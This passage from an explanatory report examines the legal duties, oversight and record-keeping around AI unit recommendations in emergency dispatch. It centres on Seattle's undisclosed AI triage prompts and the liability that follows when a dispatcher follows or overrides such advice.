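| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | The people overseeing the system can understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and have the training and authority to do so | A dispatcher can send any unit on the list, and the duty supervisor can switch the tool off |
| Use and monitoring (Article 26) | The service follows the supplier's instructions, makes sure the data it controls are suitable, and suspends use if it finds a serious risk | Someone is responsible for the age of vehicle positions |
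| Logging (Articles 12 and 26) | The system records events automatically, and the service keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Each recommendation leaves a record |
| Telling people (Article 26) | The service informs staff before it starts, and informs the people about whom the system helps to make decisions | Callers can find out that software advises on their call |
| Fundamental-rights assessment (Article 27) | Before first use, a public body describes who could be harmed and how, who oversees the system, and what happens if the harm occurs | The service considers callers with strong accents, or remote districts that could lose cover |

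Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively, in proportion to its risks, but it doesn't require a person to approve each output. A service could therefore argue that automatic dispatch followed by an immediate review is lawful for cardiac arrests. It would also have to consider Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect a person. Lawyers could dispute whether choosing between two ambulances is such a decision.

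### Binding law and advice in the United States and United Kingdom

The US has no general equivalent of the EU Act. Federal memorandum M-25-21 (2025) requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and ensure that people can intervene. It binds only those agencies, so it could apply to a control room run by the National Park Service but not to a county 911 centre.

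A local centre still has to obey health data laws. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) lists two, the federal health privacy law HIPAA and Washington state's medical records law. These laws control who may see a patient's information, but they do not set a minimum accuracy for recommendations.

State laws on AI differ and change quickly. In Texas, a law in force since January 2026 requires government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. This requirement applies much more clearly to an AI agent that answers 911 calls than to a ranked list that only a dispatcher sees.

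Standards from APCO International and NENA, the two main American associations in this field, are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. For example, a county can ignore APCO's sample requirements for CAD, but if it copies them into a contract, its supplier has to meet them. A lawyer may also cite a standard as evidence of what a careful control room does, even where it wasn't binding.

The UK has no AI act, but English health services must follow a clinical safety standard, DCB0160, when they introduce health software. It requires a clinical safety officer, a log of hazards and a written argument that the system is safe enough to use. This would cover an ambulance service's recommendation tool but not one used only for fire or police dispatch. Under the Equality Act 2010, all three services must consider how their policies affect people of different races, ages and disabilities.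 The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for publishing how a tool works, is compulsory mainly for central government, so it is largely advisory for local control rooms.

### Seattle's AI prompts

The most extensive public dispute over AI in a control room concerns Seattle. The software there assessed callers and did not choose units, so the case doesn't show how good unit recommendations are. But it does show how a city can introduce software that advises dispatchers without the public being able to judge the advice.

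Corti, the Danish company that made the software in the Copenhagen trial, signed a data-sharing agreement with Seattle's fire department in 2019. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the department at first used the AI only to check completed calls, for example to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions.

That same year, a technology officer in the city government warned in a memo that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). She advised the department to take several precautions, including making a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* reports that this advice "apparently went almost nowhere".

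In December 2023 the department switched on live prompts. The software monitors every medical 911 call, and if it predicts that a nurse line could handle the call, it displays a message on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher can ignore the message without penalty. The nurse line is in Texas and belongs to American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a video consultation, order an Uber to take the caller to a clinic, or order an ambulance.

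A transfer to the nurse line can greatly affect how long a patient waits for an ambulance. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the fire department began using the line in 2022 and changed AMR's contract at the same time. Ambulances ordered by a nurse no longer had to meet the city's time limits, and the city stopped tracking them. That year Pamela Hogan, aged 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a transfer, although she rang 911 again several times. She was later found dead in her apartment. The software's prompts played no part in her death because they didn't exist yet, but the same relaxed rules apply to callers the software now flags.

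In 2024 Corti announced that the prompts had helped raise transfers to the nurse line by 50%. The fire department later corrected this to 32%. If the prompts caused the whole rise, they account for about a quarter of transfers (32 of every 132). Neither percentage shows whether those callers belonged on the nurse line. The department had wanted dispatchers to use the line more consistently, but its medical director, Michael Sayre, acknowledged in 2025 that this hadn't happened. He nevertheless said that the department had validated the system and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. That would be a large step, because there are no published results on how the first group of patients fared.

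In late May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times began asking, the department confirmed that it had not told callers about the AI or put it through a public review. It had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off. It also couldn't give a detailed account of its payments to Corti, which total about $260,000 a year.

Seattle has a surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of technology that observes or analyses people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The city never assessed the prompts under it. It has applied its review process to other fire department technology:

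- Garcia (2022), in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, examined the department's CAD for the City Auditor. That software recommends which types of unit to send, so in Seattle the ordinary unit suggestions had a review and the AI prompts about patients didn't.
- For a proposed system that livestreams from the air, the department drafted an impact report, planned four information sessions and invited written comments, as the City of Seattle's *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire medical and rescue responses* (2026) describes.
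- For a second Corti product, an app that transcribes what crews and patients say to each other, the city prepared a privacy and AI assessment. Crews tell the patient about the app, leave it off if the patient objects, and check the transcript themselves.

A patient in Seattle can therefore refuse AI note-taking once the crew arrives, but had no way of knowing that AI was listening when they called for help. Even the app's assessment came late, as it is dated 31 August 2026 and the pilot was due to begin that month.

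### The fire department's reply and the calls to suspend the prompts

The department maintains that it has been conservative and that a trained dispatcher makes every decision. The software supports its staff, and Corti may not use Seattle's calls to train models for other customers. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard has promised to be open about AI from now on.

Members of a city council committee questioned the department in September 2026. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told them that calls were rising quickly, that his units were limited, and that the nurse line helped. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged a gap in oversight. Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed the dispatchers' final say. Committee chair Bob Kettle was more concerned about the waits, since the city can't know whether Hogan's was exceptional if it doesn't track them. Scoggins replied that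 tracking was up to AMR, because these patients "are now out of our system". Kettle wants the city to track waits and consider time limits, but AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change.

Giving dispatchers the final say only partly addresses the question in the 2019 memo of whether the software works equally well for everyone. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter co-written by the linguist Emily Bender, argues that a service can't rely on speech software until it has tested it on the accents, ages and disabilities of the people who might call. If the software misjudges one group more often, dispatchers will see more bad prompts about that group. They may correct those prompts, but checking whether they do requires comparing groups and following callers after the transfer, and the city's records stop at the transfer.

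Officials told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the program, but they didn't immediately give details. In November, after the memo became public, experts urged the city to suspend the prompts until it completed a public evaluation. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI now used*, a summary made partly with AI and so a weaker source, reports that the mayor's office has promised a public update in early 2027 on all the city's AI.

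Suspending the prompts wouldn't close the nurse line, because dispatchers were already transferring callers before they had the prompts. But some patients with minor problems would occupy ambulances needed elsewhere. Seattle could also run the software during the evaluation without showing dispatchers its advice, while researchers track what happens to the callers it would have flagged.

### What a service should be able to show after a death

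Suppose the father with chest pain dies, and his daughter asks why ambulance B, which was first on the dispatcher's list, didn't come. The service should be able to answer from records made at the time. The values here are invented.

| Record | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation as displayed | B first, A second, shown at 14:32:04 | Whether the dispatcher had advice, and what it was |
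| Data and their age | A's position was 12 seconds old, and C's was 4 minutes old | Whether the ranking used current information |
| Versions | Model 3.2, March map, response plan 17 | Whether a recent change introduced a fault |
| Dispatcher's action | Sent A at 14:32:10 | Who decided, and how quickly |
| Reason | Another crew in the north was about to come free | What she knew that the tool didn't |
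| Delivery and arrival | A's terminal acknowledged the order at 14:32:12, and the crew arrived at 14:38:20 | Whether the order got through |

Most of this comes from the log of recommendations and overrides that the service already needs for its own reviews. The last row matters because of cases like the one in Baltimore, where dispatchers believed they had passed on requests that never arrived. If the service hands a patient to someone else, as Seattle does, the record has to continue until that patient gets care.

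The age of the data matters even for facts that rarely change. *Former Seattle 911 manager says he warned city about deadly dispatch problem* (Beekman, 2022) describes another Seattle dispute, over warnings that marked certain addresses as dangerous for crews. A former manager said that some warnings rested on potentially wrong information about the residents, and the practice allegedly led to a man's death from a heart attack. To assess such a warning, an investigator needs to know who entered it, when, and whether anyone had checked it since.

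The service should also keep every input and the version of the tool used at the time, so that an expert can rerun the decision. If the rerun gives a different ranking, either the record is incomplete or the software behaves unpredictably, and the family ought to know which. The supplier's contract has to guarantee the service access to all this, because the service can't produce logs that only the supplier holds.

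The EU's six-month minimum for keeping records is too short for many inquiries. For example, the coroner's report on Kenneth Adams, who died in Dorset in October 2021, is from 2023. Storage is cheap, since a control room that handles 500 incidents a day and stores 50 kilobytes for each would fill about 9 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a better reason than cost to delete old records. A service could delete routine records after a few years but keep everything about an incident as soon as a patient dies or someone complains.

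### Who is liable

No reported judgment seems to decide who is liable when a dispatcher follows or overrides an AI recommendation about a unit. The Seattle lawsuit won't answer this question, because Hogan's estate sued over events that happened before the live prompts, and AMR settled the case in summer 2026.

Under general negligence law, liability depends on whether someone owed the patient a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. A dispatcher who follows a bad recommendation may well have acted reasonably if nothing on her screen or radio contradicted it. The next question is then whether the service, which chose the tool and was responsible for testing it, and the supplier took reasonable care. But if a crew had just told the dispatcher that they weren't ready and she sent them because the tool ranked them first, the recommendation would be a poor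 defence.

If a dispatcher overrides good advice and the patient dies, the family's lawyer will have a record that the computer recommended sending someone else. That doesn't prove negligence, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly. The dispatcher's recorded reason is the best evidence that her decision was reasonable. Without it, the service has to rely on her memory of a decision she made in a few seconds, possibly years earlier.

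In either case the claim is usually against her employer, which generally pays for mistakes that staff make at work. Many American states also give public bodies or 911 staff some immunity, often with an exception for gross negligence. A supplier's liability depends partly on its contract, which may limit what it owes the service. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, so a person injured by a software defect can claim against the maker without proving carelessness. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

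Causation may be the hardest part to prove. In the survival model used for the earlier ambulance example, about 49% of patients survive a cardiac arrest with immediate resuscitation and about 42% after a minute's delay. Of every 100 patients who wait the extra minute, 58 die, and about seven of those would have lived without the delay. The chance that the delay caused a particular death is therefore about 12%, but a civil court normally requires more than 50%. Evidence about the individual patient could raise that figure, and some American states allow a claim for a lost chance of survival, but many families would still lose their cases.

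The same one-minute delay would cause about 35 more deaths a year in a service that attends 500 cardiac arrests. A tool could do that much harm without any single family being able to prove its case. Lawsuits and inquests are unlikely to reveal the harm because they examine one death at a time. A service would find it only by comparing response times and survival with and without the tool.
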